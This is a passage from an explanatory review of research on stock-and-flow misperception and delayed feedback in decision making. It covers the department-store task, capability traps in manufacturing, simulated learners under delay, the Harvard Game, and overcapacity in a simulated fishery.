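Cronin and colleagues attribute many of these errors to the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock moves like its inflow. Some people match the stock to the inflow, and others to the net flow (inflow minus outflow). The students who chose minute 8 apparently used the net flow, since the inflow peaked at minute 4.

Suppose a program has 50 faults. Each week its developers add ten more by mistake and remove six. After four weeks they become more careful and add only eight a week, and later they add fewer still.

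| Weeks | Faults added per week | Faults removed per week | Weekly change | Total at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–4 | 10 | 6 | +4 | 66 |
| 5–8 | 8 | 6 | +2 | 74 |
| 9–12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 74 |
| 13–24 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 50 |

In week 5, the inflow falls by 20% and the net flow halves, but the total still rises by two faults a week. Someone who assumed that the total follows either flow would expect it to fall. By week 12, the developers are adding 40% fewer faults a week than at the start, but the program has 24 more faults than it began with. They then have to remove more faults than they add for 12 weeks to get back to 50.

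The heuristic works in the common case where the net flow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too and the two curves look alike. Cronin and colleagues give the example of the US national debt, which was strongly correlated with the annual deficit between 1950 and 2005. Someone who learned from those years that the two rise together might expect a smaller deficit to reduce the debt, but any deficit adds to it.

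Cronin and colleagues tested the heuristic directly by giving each of 282 MIT students one of eight simple patterns of people entering and leaving a store, and asking them to graph the number of people inside. Only 54% drew the right shape, and 71% of the wrong graphs copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

Many of these mistakes were mild, though. In one pattern, the inflow rose steadily above a constant outflow, so the number inside should have risen more and more steeply. More than half of the students got this wrong, but nearly all of those who did drew a straight line going up, so their only error was the shape.

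In the pattern most like the fault example, the inflow fell steadily but stayed above the outflow until the end. By the paper's percentages, about 15% of the students drew the number inside falling along with the inflow, while at least three-quarters correctly drew it rising. When the inflow rose but stayed below the outflow, about 18% wrongly drew the number inside rising. Only a minority of these highly trained students made the error that would lead someone to miss a growing number of faults. That error is probably more common among people with less training, since many of the George Mason students failed the warm-up.

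### Do the questions cause the errors?

Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen argue in *On the importance of behavioral operational research* that the department-store task misleads people who do understand accumulation. The first two questions are about peaks in the lines, which encourages people to look for the other answers there too. The jagged lines draw attention to the moments when the store fills and empties fastest, and the "can't be determined" box suggests that a hard question may have no answer. None of the questions is directly about when the number of people in the store rises and falls.

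They tested revised questionnaires in Finland, mostly on engineering students. In three of their four experiments, they gave the original questionnaire to a randomly chosen comparison group. The table shows how many people in those three experiments correctly identified the minute when the most people were inside. The first two revisions also left out the questions about when the most people entered and when the most people left.

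| Changes to the questionnaire | Revised | Original |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct question about rise and fall, smoother graph, no box | 88% | 41% |
| Direct question split into two, no box | 58% | 57% |
| No question about the emptiest minute | 69% | 44% |
| Written explanation required | 70% | 44% |
| Written explanation required, no question about the emptiest minute | 55% | 44% |

The first revision more than doubled the share of correct answers, and raised it from 24% to 72% for the emptiest minute. In the experiment without a comparison group, 63 students answered the same questions with the original jagged graph, and 90% found the fullest minute, so the smoother lines were probably not essential.

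The other results are harder to explain. Asking separately when the number rose and when it fell brought no gain, although it should have helped about as much as asking both at once. Leaving out the hardest question seemed to help, and so did requiring an explanation, but doing both made no significant difference. Each of those groups had about 50 people, so chance may account for some of this inconsistency. The experiments do not establish which features of the original task make it difficult.

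The direct question also takes people through part of the solution, because someone who has just written that the number rose until minute 13 and then fell has nearly worked out when it was highest. Still, students had to compare the two flows to answer it, and over 80% of those who got it in its single form answered correctly. Most of them evidently knew the rule, while more than half of those with the original questionnaire failed to use it. This fits the drawings, in which most students got the direction right.

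Changing only the shape of the graph does not seem to help. *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure* (Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues, 2017) tested 18 versions of the graph on 957 people recruited online. The versions differed in where the lines crossed, how much larger one area between them was than the other, and which area was larger. Participants picked the larger area about 98% of the time. But when they answered the four questions about one of the graphs, only 18% found the minute when the total was highest, and 13% found the minute when it was lowest. None of the three features made a significant difference.

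This makes it unlikely that people fail because they cannot compare the areas. It does not answer the criticism of the questions, because Gonzalez and colleagues kept all four questions and the box. They also report two findings that support the critics. In a 2014 study by Korzilius and others, people who thought aloud during the task concentrated on the peaks. Fischer and Gonzalez found in 2016 that fewer people failed when the questions drew attention to the overall trend instead of a single moment.

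Larger changes to the presentation may also help. In *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?*, people did better with pictures that showed each flow as an amount per unit of time. Funke argues in *How we conceptualize climate change* that people understand such problems better in words than in graphs. The wording probably matters, since a text version of the department-store task that only listed the numbers for each minute did not help.

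A more recent experiment avoided most of the features the critics object to, and many people still answered wrongly. Boz-Yılmaz and Boduroglu (2024), in *Understanding patterns of accumulation*, showed 640 people two smooth graphs of running totals, such as the number of people vaccinated in two countries. Nothing flowed out, and both totals had reached the same level after 20 weeks, but one was now growing faster. When asked which would reach a target first or was more likely to go viral, about 62% correctly chose the faster-growing total, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Almost everyone who explained their choice by the rate of increase was right. However, some wrong answers came from outside beliefs, such as the view that a country does better to start vaccinating early, so they may not show a misunderstanding of accumulation.

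For someone monitoring the program's faults, it makes little difference whether people lack the rule or fail to apply it. A manager who sees new faults fall from ten to eight a week is in much the same position as a student with the original questionnaire, because nobody has asked whether the developers are adding more faults than they remove. The harm can keep growing while the number of new faults falls, even if the manager would have answered that question correctly. In this example, the manager also knows both numbers every week. If some faults are only discovered months later, the manager has to estimate how many are being added before comparing that with how many are being removed.

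## How delay teaches the wrong strategy

In the example of the faulty program, the manager only had to judge whether faults were piling up. A factory manager also decides how much time staff spend preventing faults instead of producing goods. Production brings immediate benefits, while prevention may bring larger ones later. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, studied what managers learned from this choice in the electronic components division of a large American carmaker.

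### Pressure that seems to work

Repenning and Sterman drew on 64 interviews with 56 people, company records, and observation of the work. Before the reforms they studied, senior managers tracked the output of individual machines, and supervisors who missed a target expected trouble. A supervisor whose line was producing 20% scrap would run it faster to meet the target instead of stopping it for repairs.

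A worn cutting tool spoils parts until someone replaces it, so one unsolved problem causes a steady flow of defects. The stock of these problems grows as machines wear and shrinks as people repair and improve the machines. If workers cut maintenance slightly but still fix problems faster than new ones appear, quality keeps improving and the cut looks harmless. Quality starts to fall only when problems appear faster than workers fix them, which may be months after the first cut.

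Suppose output is too low and the manager demands more effort. Workers who have no time to spare can comply only by skipping maintenance and improvement. Output soon rises. The manager sees the increase but not the skipped work, and concludes that the workers had been holding back. Months later, machines begin to fail and output drops. The manager has learned that pressure works, and so applies more of it. Repenning and Sterman call the decline of the process a "capability trap" and the manager's growing conviction that workers are holding back a "self-confirming attribution error".

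One project manager said that when his part of a product fell behind, his boss made him phone in hourly reports until the part met its specifications. The team soon solved the problem, which confirmed the boss's belief that stepping in had been right. But the team had already been working around the clock, and the calls took up some of its time.

Pressure can also make a false belief come true. Supervisors kept secret stocks of half-finished parts so their machines would never stand idle. Engineers called their weekly progress meeting the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule. A manager who discovered either practice had real evidence of dishonesty, though the pressure had helped cause it.

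Repenning and Sterman had to infer some of this. The managers who blamed undisciplined staff were mostly in product development. Factory managers said little about what they had believed before the reforms, so the researchers relied on the targets and penalties of the time and on what people remembered.

Comparing two reforms led by the same executive gives some evidence that delay mattered. The first cut the time a product spent in the factory from about 15 days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. At the pilot plant, it fell by more than half in the first year, so the executive had to defend the programme for only a few months before it showed results. The second reform introduced a new method for developing products, and a single development project took over three years. None of the engineers interviewed thought the method had materially changed their work, and managers blamed the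 engineers' lack of discipline.

Repenning and Sterman attribute the different outcomes to the different delays, but the second reform also had other problems. The engineers on the first pilot project didn't have computers powerful enough for the new design software, and when better ones arrived, the rest of the organisation couldn't use their output. The method also relied on a library of reusable designs that was almost empty. Delay explains the empty library, since engineers had to fill it before anyone could benefit, but it doesn't explain the inadequate computers. Two reforms in one company aren't enough to show how much of the failure was due to delay.

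### Crediting the wrong month

A simulation can isolate delay in a way that a factory study can't. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, an early version of work they published in 2009, simulate a manager who divides 100 units of resources among three activities, such as production, maintenance and improvement. Output in period $t$ is

$$P(t) = \prod_j A_j(t - T_j)^{\alpha_j}$$

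$A_j(t - T_j)$ is what the manager gave activity $j$ in an earlier period, and $T_j$ is the number of periods the activity takes to affect output. The symbol $\prod$ means the terms for all the activities are multiplied together, so neglecting any one activity lowers output. The exponents $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and the best constant policy gives each activity a share equal to its exponent. The formula has a single smooth peak, so a learner cannot get stuck on a lower one.

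The manager doesn't know $T_j$ and works with an estimate, $\tau_j$. She credits today's output to the allocation she made $\tau_j$ periods ago, $A_j(t - \tau_j)$. If $\tau_j$ differs from $T_j$, she credits the wrong decision.

Suppose, in a version with two activities, that a manager has 100 hours a month to divide between production and improvement, and both exponents are ½. Output is then the square root of the product of production hours and improvement hours. Production hours affect output in the same month. Improvement hours take four months to affect it, but the manager believes they work at once. She has long spent 80 hours on production and 20 on improvement. She tries a 64/36 split for two months, then returns to 80/20.

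| Month | Production hours | Improvement hours | Improvement hours taking effect | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40.0 |
| 1–2 | 64 | 36 | 20 | 35.8 |
| 3–4 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40.0 |
| 5–6 | 80 | 20 | 36 | 53.7 |
| 7 onwards | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40.0 |

Output falls as soon as she invests in improvement and recovers as soon as she stops. The improvement raises output in months 5 and 6, but by then she is back at 80/20 and credits that policy. If she had kept to 64/36, it would have produced 48 units a month, compared with 40 for 80/20 and 50 for the best policy, 50/50. But her output averaged 35.8 units in the two months at 64/36 and 46.8 in the four months after, so investing in improvement seems to have been a mistake.

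The 53.7 units in months 5 and 6 are more than any constant policy can produce, because the manager gets the benefit of 80 hours of production and 36 of improvement while using only 100 hours. This makes the 80/20 split look better than even the best policy.

Slow changes can mislead her as well. Suppose she has long spent 20 hours on production and 80 on improvement, and starts moving ten hours a month into production. Output rises from 40 to a peak of 70 when she reaches 70 hours of production and 30 of improvement, then dips when she goes on to 80/20. If she only noted where output peaked, she would think 70/30 was the best split. But once the effects of the earlier improvement work have faded, that split yields about 46. If she then tried to move back towards improvement, output would at first fall further.

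### Four ways of learning

The result might depend on how the simulated manager learns, so Rahmandad and colleagues tested four learning procedures, from crude to very sophisticated.

With reinforcement, the manager raises the value of whatever she credits with a good result, and her older experiences gradually fade. She then divides her resources in proportion to these values. In the standard setting, the reward is output raised to the 12th power. In the example, output in month 5 is 53.7 units, 1.5 times the output in month 1, so each hour she credits with the month 5 output gains about 130 times as much value as an hour she credits with the month 1 output.

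With myopic search, she tries small random changes to her current policy. If output is at least as good as its recent average, she gradually moves towards the allocation she believes produced it. Otherwise she keeps her current policy. In the example, reinforcement and myopic search would both keep her close to 80/20.

With the correlation procedure, she checks whether output has recently been higher when she gave an activity more resources. If so, she gives that activity even more, which can lead her to allocations she has never tried. In the example, output is high when she spends many hours on production, so she would move even further towards production.

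In the regression procedure, the manager knows the formula for output and only has to estimate its exponents. Every few periods she works out which exponents best fit all the data so far, and adjusts her policy towards what those estimates imply. Few real managers could do this, but the procedure tests whether better reasoning solves the problem.

In all four procedures, the manager also experiments at random around her policy. She experiments widely while this improves her results and less once they stop improving. Experimenting less is sensible near the best policy, but she can also stop looking for a better one because she has misread her results.

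Each simulation ran for 240 periods, or 20 years if a period is a month. Without delays, regression and correlation ended at almost 100% of the best possible output, myopic search at 97% and reinforcement at 94%. A few poor runs brought down the averages for myopic search and reinforcement. A manager who picked a policy at random and never changed it would have averaged 74.5%.

Rahmandad and colleagues then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to 16 periods, while the simulated manager still treated it as immediate. As the delay grew, all four procedures eventually did worse than the random policy. Many simulated managers stopped experimenting and settled on a poor policy as if it were the best available.

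In another 3,000 simulations, the researchers varied the true delay and the manager's estimate of it independently between 0 and 16 periods, and also varied the settings of the learning procedures. The last column of the table shows the average percentage points lost per period of error in the manager's estimate.

| Procedure | Average output (% of best) | Runs that settled | Loss per period of misjudged delay |
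|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regression | 84.5 | 94.5% | 2.6 |
| Correlation | 76.5 | 56.4% | 1.8 |
| Myopic search | 62.8 | 80.1% | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement | 76.6 | 99.4% | 0.7 |

Regression did best on average but lost the most for each period its estimate of the delay was off. An estimate ten periods off would lower its performance by about 26 percentage points, compared with seven for reinforcement. Regression is more sensitive to these errors because its advantage comes from precise calculation, and a wrong delay gives it mismatched data to calculate from. The lower averages don't measure the effect of delay alone, since some of the other settings also made learning harder.

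### Quick returns in a simulated service firm

Rahmandad and Gary (2023), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, ran two experiments with a simulated service firm to test whether delay also leads real people towards quick returns. In Rahmandad and Ton's model of such firms, from *If higher pay is profitable, why is it so rare?*, profit has two separate peaks, one with low pay and simple jobs and the other with high pay and more varied jobs. A mixture of the two is less profitable.

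*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, apparently an early report of the first experiment, describes a firm of this kind in which the high-pay strategy was 50% more profitable than the low-pay one. Moving towards high pay cost money at first, because the firm had to build a capable workforce before profits rose. Cutting pay and simplifying jobs could bring quick savings.

The researchers recruited 859 people online and kept the 249 who passed a strict test of attention and understanding and then completed the task attentively. Each participant ran the firm four times for 24 simulated quarters, setting pay and job design each quarter. The researchers randomly assigned participants to short or long delays, and to results with or without random noise. After the practice rounds, participants chose the strategy they thought would be most profitable in the long run, and the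 researchers paid them according to how good that strategy was.

Participants with long delays chose lower pay and simpler jobs. Without noise in the results, a long delay reduced the profit of the final strategy by 3,448 units on the simulation's scale (standard error 1,007). Noise reduced profit by 1,603 units when delays were short, but by only about 230 when they were long. Perhaps people with long delays had learned so little about the better strategy that noise could not reduce their profit much further.

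Delay clearly shifted the average profit, but delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together explained only 7% of the variation in profits between participants. The strict selection of participants makes inattention an unlikely explanation for their poor choices.

Rahmandad and Gary found that longer delays moved experienced managers, as well as general participants, towards strategies with quick returns. This tendency does harm only when the quick strategy is worse, and it would have protected the firm if the slow strategy had wasted money.

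Delays and uncertainty also made people more likely to stay with their initial strategy. Managers were more confident in their prior beliefs than the general participants, and did worse when the simulated firm didn't work as they expected. Some persistence is reasonable, since late and noisy results are weak evidence against a belief based on years of work. But the managers may have learned the wrong lesson from those years because they worked under the same delays, as happened in Repenning and Sterman's account of the factory.

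Rahmandad and Gary suggest that delays and uncertainty could therefore make firms more alike, especially if their managers start out with similar beliefs. If so, the fact that most firms in an industry pay low wages is weak evidence that low wages are the most profitable choice. Each firm may have tried higher wages too briefly to find out, or never tried them.

### What delay does without human error

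The regression learner in the simulations keeps a record of every decision, has a correct model of how output depends on those decisions, and has no preference for quick results. It can still settle on a poor policy, so this kind of failure does not require forgetfulness or impatience.

But the regression learner does assume the wrong delay, and this error causes most of its poor performance. Simulated output contains no random noise, so a regression with the right delay would fit the data exactly and recover the right exponents. In the 3,000 simulations, a longer true delay did not lower the regression learner's performance once the researchers controlled for the size of this error. It also did not clearly lower the performance of reinforcement or myopic search.

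The correlation procedure, however, lost about 1.7 percentage points for each extra period of true delay, even when the error in the estimated delay stayed the same. Delay does harm here even when the learner knows its length. If she knows that results take three periods, she can work out how she should have changed her policy three periods ago. But she has kept experimenting since then, so that change may now be out of date or even in the wrong direction.

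A fully rational manager would also question her estimate of the delay. Rahmandad and colleagues left this kind of learning out of their model, but the regression learner could have done it fairly easily by repeating its calculation for every delay from 0 to 16 periods and keeping the one that fitted the data exactly. A real factory's records are noisy, so no delay would fit them exactly, and several might fit about equally well. Rahmandad and colleagues point out that researchers took decades to agree on how long the delays in capital investment are. A manager who has stopped experimenting also gets no evidence that a better policy exists.

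Even a known delay gives the learner more possibilities to sort out. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) found in simulations that the learning task's complexity grows exponentially with the delay. Someone who chooses between two options every month can make 16 different sequences of choices in four months, but 4,096 in a year. The simulated learners also tended to undervalue the first steps of a long-term strategy and give it up before its benefits arrived. Rahmandad's learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach the correct values eventually if it can explore without limit, but a firm that has to make a profit every year can't do that.

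People also give too little weight to feedback that arrives late. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026), in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, had people choose repeatedly between colours or patterns that earned points. Participants saw some of the points at once and the rest after their next choice. Both parts counted equally towards a payment at the end of the session, so there was no reason to favour the early one. Yet participants gave the immediate points 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed ones in the first study and 1.4 times as much in the second. This bias grew with practice in both studies.

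## Competing explanations of why people fail

Delayed results can lead even a careful learner to the wrong policy, but people also make mistakes that delay alone doesn't explain. Researchers disagree about what causes these mistakes, partly because their experiments differed in what was delayed, what people could see and how long they practised.

| Experiment | What came late | What people could see | Practice | Benchmark | Result |
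|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and Nählinder, units kept at base | Arrival of units | Whole map | 20 fires | Units needed | Same response to near and distant fires |
| Brehmer and Elg, fires with corrections | Arrival of units | Map and right answer | 60 fires | Best opening orders | No measurable improvement in training |
| Sterman, beer game | Deliveries | Own stock, incoming orders | 1 game | Simple rule | Ten times the cost |
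| Croson and colleagues, constant demand | Deliveries | Demand, outstanding orders | 1 game | No cost | Median cost $9,151 |
| Sterman, investment game | New capital | All but future demand | 1 game | Best score, 19 | Average score 591 |
| Diehl, inventory game | Side effect on sales | Its strength and delay | 13 versions | Lowest possible cost | Strong side effects did harm, delay hardly any |
| Özgün and Barlas, T-shirt game | Production | Stock, not the length of delay | 8 delayed games | Perfect play | Only delay did harm |
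| Paich and Sterman, new product | Capacity | 19 variables | 5 games | Simple rule | Profit rose from 13% to 63% |
| Fu and Gonzalez, one-person beer game | Deliveries | Stock and supply line | 20 games | None | Costs fell by 61–76% |
| Cronin and colleagues, department store | Nothing | Both flows | 1 graph | Right answer | 44% found the fullest minute |
| Rahmandad and Gary, service firm | Gains from higher pay | Quarterly results | 4 runs | Group with short delays | Long delays led to lower pay |

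In every experiment with an absolute benchmark, most people fell short of it. They fell short in the investment game, where nearly all the information was on the screen, and in the department-store task, where nothing was delayed, so neither hidden information nor delay can be the whole cause. The experiments differ most on the effect of practice, which made no measurable difference to Brehmer and Elg's students but helped Fu and Gonzalez's players a great deal. The sizes of the failures can't be compared because the benchmarks differ so much.

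### Four explanations and their predictions

If Sterman is right that people misperceive feedback, more data won't help them much, because they will fit the data into a faulty mental model. People who know how the system works should do better and keep their advantage when the numbers change.

Brehmer and Nählinder suspected that their students had more trouble with the quantities than with the dynamics. A student may know that a fire spreads while a unit is travelling, but not whether it will cover one square or four by the time the unit arrives. People with this difficulty should get the direction of a change right more often than its size, and should prefer rules that make the exact size unimportant, such as sending plenty of units.

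Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere proposed instance-based learning theory in 2003. On their account, a person stores each decision as an instance, which includes the situation, the choice and how well they expect it to turn out. Beginners have few instances and rely on rules of thumb. With experience, they recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one, recall what they did then and adjust it. If people fail because they have too few instances, they should improve with long practice in similar conditions, even if they can't explain how the system works, but lose much of this gain when conditions change.

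Another possible explanation is that people learn sensibly from poor evidence. If so, an ideal learner with the same experience would make the same mistakes, and people with full information would do well.

### Two buttons and a ten-step memory

Psychologists have tested the last of these explanations with the Harvard Game, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two buttons. One always pays better at the moment, but pressing it reduces what both buttons pay over the next ten choices. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, had 12 students make 800 choices, each of which won either two cents or nothing. If a student had pressed the long-term button in $n$ of the last ten choices, the chances of winning were

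$$p_{\text{long}} = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{n}{10} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{short}} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{n}{10}$$

A student who presses the long-term button gives up a one-third chance of winning now, but the chance of winning rises by one fifteenth on each of the next ten choices, or two-thirds in total. The gain is twice the loss, so the student should keep pressing this button until the last five choices, when too few choices remain for the gain to exceed the loss. Pressing it every time would earn about $10.67, compared with $5.33 for the short-term button.

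The students pressed the long-term button 46% of the time and earned an average of $7.72. As a group, they did not improve over the 800 choices. Earlier researchers often attributed such results to impulsiveness, but the game gives players misleading evidence. Someone who presses the buttons at random will have an $n$ of about five, and will win two-thirds of the time with the short-term button and one-third with the long-term one. These win rates are reversed for someone who always presses the same button.

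Sims and colleagues compared the students with an ideal learner, a program that drew the best possible inferences from any record of choices and results. They ran it on each student's record after 400 choices. From about half of the records, it inferred that the short-term button was better in the long run. It also favoured that button when it made its own choices. With random choices, it would have needed more than 20,000 trials, or about 24 hours in the laboratory, to infer that the long-term button was better.

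The delay accounts for much of this difficulty. When payoffs depended on the last five choices instead of ten, the program learned about a hundred times faster. It also learned faster when it repeated its previous choice 75% of the time, because long runs of one button show more clearly what that button pays when pressed all the time. With those runs, it could work out the payoffs in roughly 800 trials, the number the students had. The students' evidence was therefore poor partly because of how they chose, but they could not have known that runs would help.

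The program started with almost no assumptions about how past choices might matter. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that people who guess a simple pattern could learn faster. Their comparison shows that choosing the wrong button isn't proof of short-sightedness, though it doesn't show that the students reasoned as well as anyone could.

### Nothing left to learn

*What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?* (Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec, 2021) tested whether people would do well if they didn't have to learn the payoffs. Online participants pressed a blue or a green button 500 times, and the payoff again depended on the last ten choices. The researchers told some participants more about the game than others. In Warwick Business School's *Why do managers make bad strategic decisions?*, Denrell reports that even participants with full information chose the best option 68% of the time.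 Choosing at random would have given about 50%, so they were only about a third of the way from chance to perfect play.

Other participants got the full information and had to work out a solution without pressing any buttons. Their solutions did worse in the long run, so the pull of immediate rewards during play can't be the only reason people choose badly. Trying things out also seems to have helped.

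Sensible learning can't explain these failures, because participants had nothing left to learn. The researchers found that people searched unsystematically and settled on an adequate but inferior rule. *Do experience and markets eliminate strategic opportunities*, a seminar abstract that appears to describe the same research, adds that participants paid limited attention to how their choices changed the state of the game. Letting them trade in a market made the failures worse. Similarly, in an experiment on building skills by Gunawardena, Friesen and Kalayci (2025), most people who began with a poor strategy kept it throughout, despite experience and information about their peers.

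Poor evidence may still matter in games where people do have to learn. The students in Sims's experiment, who had very little information, chose the better button 46% of the time, compared with 68% for Rahmandad's fully informed participants. But the experiments used different people and payoffs, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of information.

Whether the result contradicts Sterman's explanation depends on what counts as a mental model. If it means only knowing the rules that link choices to payoffs, participants had a correct model and still failed. If it also includes the ability to work out what those rules imply several steps ahead, many participants may have lacked one. Those who thought systematically about trade-offs over time did significantly better, which supports the broader definition, though they may just have been better at this kind of problem.

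People can do well without a full model of the task. Stillwell and Tunney (2012), in *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities*, used a simplified Harvard Game that displayed the immediate points from each choice separately from the playing time it used up. Participants who chose well knew which button increased the time used per choice and which decreased it, but not exactly how their last ten choices determined it.

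Lack of effort seems an unlikely explanation, at least in this game. Participants paid per point averaged 5,021 points, and those paid a fixed amount averaged 5,026. In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss (2022) offer a broader explanation, in which emotions and motives interact with thinking to produce errors. They observed people managing a simulated chocolate company, Sahel tribe and fire service, and described 24 kinds of error. They did not measure how common each error was, so their list can't show how much emotion contributes.

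### What practised players remember

Practice gives people more instances to draw on. Gonzalez and Quesada (2003), in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making: The Recognition Process*, had 64 students run a simulated water plant 18 times. They had to empty 22 tanks by a set of deadlines, with only five pumps usable at once. In preliminary tests, people had processed about 76% of the water on time in their first run and levelled off at about 95% after more than 50 runs.

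The 64 students improved, and their decisions became more similar from one run to the next. Those who made more similar decisions performed better, and similarity accounted for 18.5% of the variation in performance. This is consistent with people recognising situations and reusing what had worked. However, a student who worked out a good schedule by reasoning would also repeat it, so similar decisions may be a result of learning and not its cause.

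Martin and colleagues built a computer model that learned the beer game from instances. At first it ordered what its customer had ordered, adjusted for changes in stock and backlog. As it gained experience, it retrieved similar states from earlier games and their outcomes. Over 20 games, its average costs fell much as human players' did, although it learned faster and did not perform quite as well.

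The model shows that memory could produce much of the improvement, but it avoids the problem of credit assignment because it does not record how well each decision turned out. Martin and colleagues left this out because the late feedback made it hard to determine. The model's orders depended on demand, stock and backlog, but people also seem to learn to consider the supply line, which Fu and Gonzalez's players talked about more as they gained experience.

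Brehmer and Elg's students failed to improve over 60 corrected fires, which a lack of instances does not easily explain. But the mix of fires in training affected their later choices, as it would if they were recalling past answers. They may have remembered how often each answer was right without learning to recognise which fires needed which answer.

### Knowing the loop and knowing the level

Bakken (1989), in *Learning in dynamic simulation games*, compared what good and poor players understood about Sterman's investment game. He had 50 MIT students play it as homework and write a report. The self-reinforcing loop between orders and demand was mentioned by 63% of the 11 best players and 67% of the six worst. But all of the best players wrote about the level at which the economy would balance, compared with a third of the worst.

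The numbers are small, and students who had done well may have found it easier to work out the balance afterwards. Still, the result suggests that players need to know both that a feedback loop exists and how much capacity to aim for.

One student, who thought aloud as she played, decided after a bad first game that "careful ordering is better". Her understanding of the economy improved as she noticed the loop in her second game and the balance point in her third, but she kept her cautious rule. When Bakken changed the game so that demand grew steadily, the rule was disastrous, and she needed three more games to give it up.

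People can also know that the future matters but misjudge how much. In *Human Decision Making in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, participants with a limited budget accepted or rejected a series of improvements to a product. They did well when the cost of an improvement stayed the same, but much worse when it rose halfway through. Impatience would explain why many gave too little weight to the future when the cost stayed the same, but not why many gave it too much weight when the cost rose.

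No explanation fits all of these results, and each implies a different remedy:

| Explanation | Fits | Does not fit easily | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty mental models | Players who knew the structure earned more in the new-product game | Poor play in the Harvard Game with full information | Teach loops, delays and accumulation |
| Trouble with quantities | Students responded alike to near and distant fires | Beer players who heard the exact stock target still neglected their orders | Have a computer calculate the amounts |
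| Too few instances | Costs fell greatly over 20 beer games | No measurable gain over 60 corrected fires | Give long practice in varied conditions |
| Sensible learning from poor evidence | An ideal learner also chose the wrong button | Poor play in the Harvard Game with full information | Test each policy for longer and show its later effects |

### When acting and correcting is enough

People don't always need to understand a system to control it. Suppose a patient has illness A with a probability of 60% or illness B with a probability of 40%, and the right treatment works in a day. A doctor who treats A first, and switches if the patient is no better, cures everyone in an average of 1.4 days. A perfect diagnosis would reduce that to one day, saving less than half a day. If the treatments take 30 days to work, it would save an average of 12 days. And if the wrong treatment kills one patient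 in ten, treating A first without a diagnosis would kill four in every hundred patients.

Kleinmuntz (1985), in *Cognitive Heuristics and Feedback in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, explored this trade-off with a simulated medical task. He had computer models diagnose and treat patients using various rules of thumb, and compared them with a strategy based on statistical decision theory and with random trial and error. The features of the task that involved feedback largely determined whether a simple rule did well or badly. They affected the results more than how well symptoms distinguished the diseases or how common each disease was. Research on one-off judgements had concentrated on symptoms and disease rates, so it missed much of what matters when a doctor can try again.

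In *The value of action and inference in dynamic decision making*, Kleinmuntz and Thomas (1987) then gave people a task of this kind. They varied the risk of the treatments, which affected how far people could correct earlier mistakes, and whether people had an aid that made treatment results easier to interpret. Both changes affected performance. But most participants did not rely on trying treatments and correcting mistakes, even when this would have worked better than trying to diagnose the disease first.

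This is almost the opposite of what happened in the Harvard Game, where most people used trial and error although thinking through the trade-offs would have worked better. A general tendency to think too little can't explain both results. People may be poor at judging which approach suits a task. Acting and correcting works when results come quickly, mistakes do little harm, and it is clear which action caused each result.

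## Do the results hold for experienced professionals?

Most participants in these experiments were students with little time to learn each task. People who have run factories or fought fires for 20 years may have learned what a short simulation can't teach. We therefore need to know whether professionals do better than students in the laboratory, whether real organisations make the same errors, and whether people who score well in a microworld are also better at their jobs.

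### A fleet for an untouched fish stock

Some of the earlier experiments included professionals. Several of Sterman's investors were company presidents, and logistics professionals who played the beer game neglected their supply lines much as students did. For *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), Erling Moxnes recruited most of his 83 participants from Norway's fisheries sector. They included boat owners, regulators and fishery researchers, according to his later paper *The Tragedy of Overshoots*.

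Each participant had exclusive rights to their own copy of a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. On average, participants built 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level, and they ended up with large fleets and tight limits on what the boats could catch. The tragedy of the commons, which economists often use to explain overfishing, cannot explain this result. It applies when each boat owner keeps the profit from an extra catch but shares the damage with everyone else, and here each participant bore all the damage.

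An unfished stock is misleading because it contains many years of growth. Suppose a sea can hold 100,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of $S$ thousand tonnes grows by $0.4S(1 - S/100)$ thousand tonnes a year. Growth is fastest, at 10,000 tonnes a year, when the stock is half its maximum. If each boat catches 1% of the stock every year, 20 boats will gradually reduce the stock to that level, and can then catch 10,000 tonnes a year indefinitely. The table compares this fleet with one that grows by 60%, to 32 boats, after the first year.

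| Year | Catch with 20 boats (thousand tonnes) | Catch with 32 boats from year 2 (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 12.9 | 16.3 |
| 8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| Eventually | 10.0 | 6.4 |

The larger fleet catches more fish for about six years, so an owner who judged the new boats by their results would think them a good investment. The owner couldn't recognize the mistake from a falling catch either, because the catch also falls with the right number of boats.

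Moxnes's participants behaved much as if they followed a simple rule of adding boats as long as profits grew. When they should have stopped, their profits were large and still rising, and they had only uncertain information about how fast the fish reproduced.

Participants' professions seem to have made little difference. In *Ecological and evolutionary effects of harvesting* (2013), Diaz Pauli and Heino report that 74% of participants harvested more than the maximum sustainable yield, whatever their background. That percentage overstates the failure if it includes the early years, when a large catch is the right way to bring down an untouched stock. The excess capacity is better evidence of failure. In *Do Numerical Simulation and Optimization Results Improve Management?* (2000), Brekke and Moxnes also cite Moxnes's experiment and one by Bakken as signs that students and real decision makers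 differ little in such tasks. But dividing the 83 participants by profession leaves small groups, so only a large difference would be clear.

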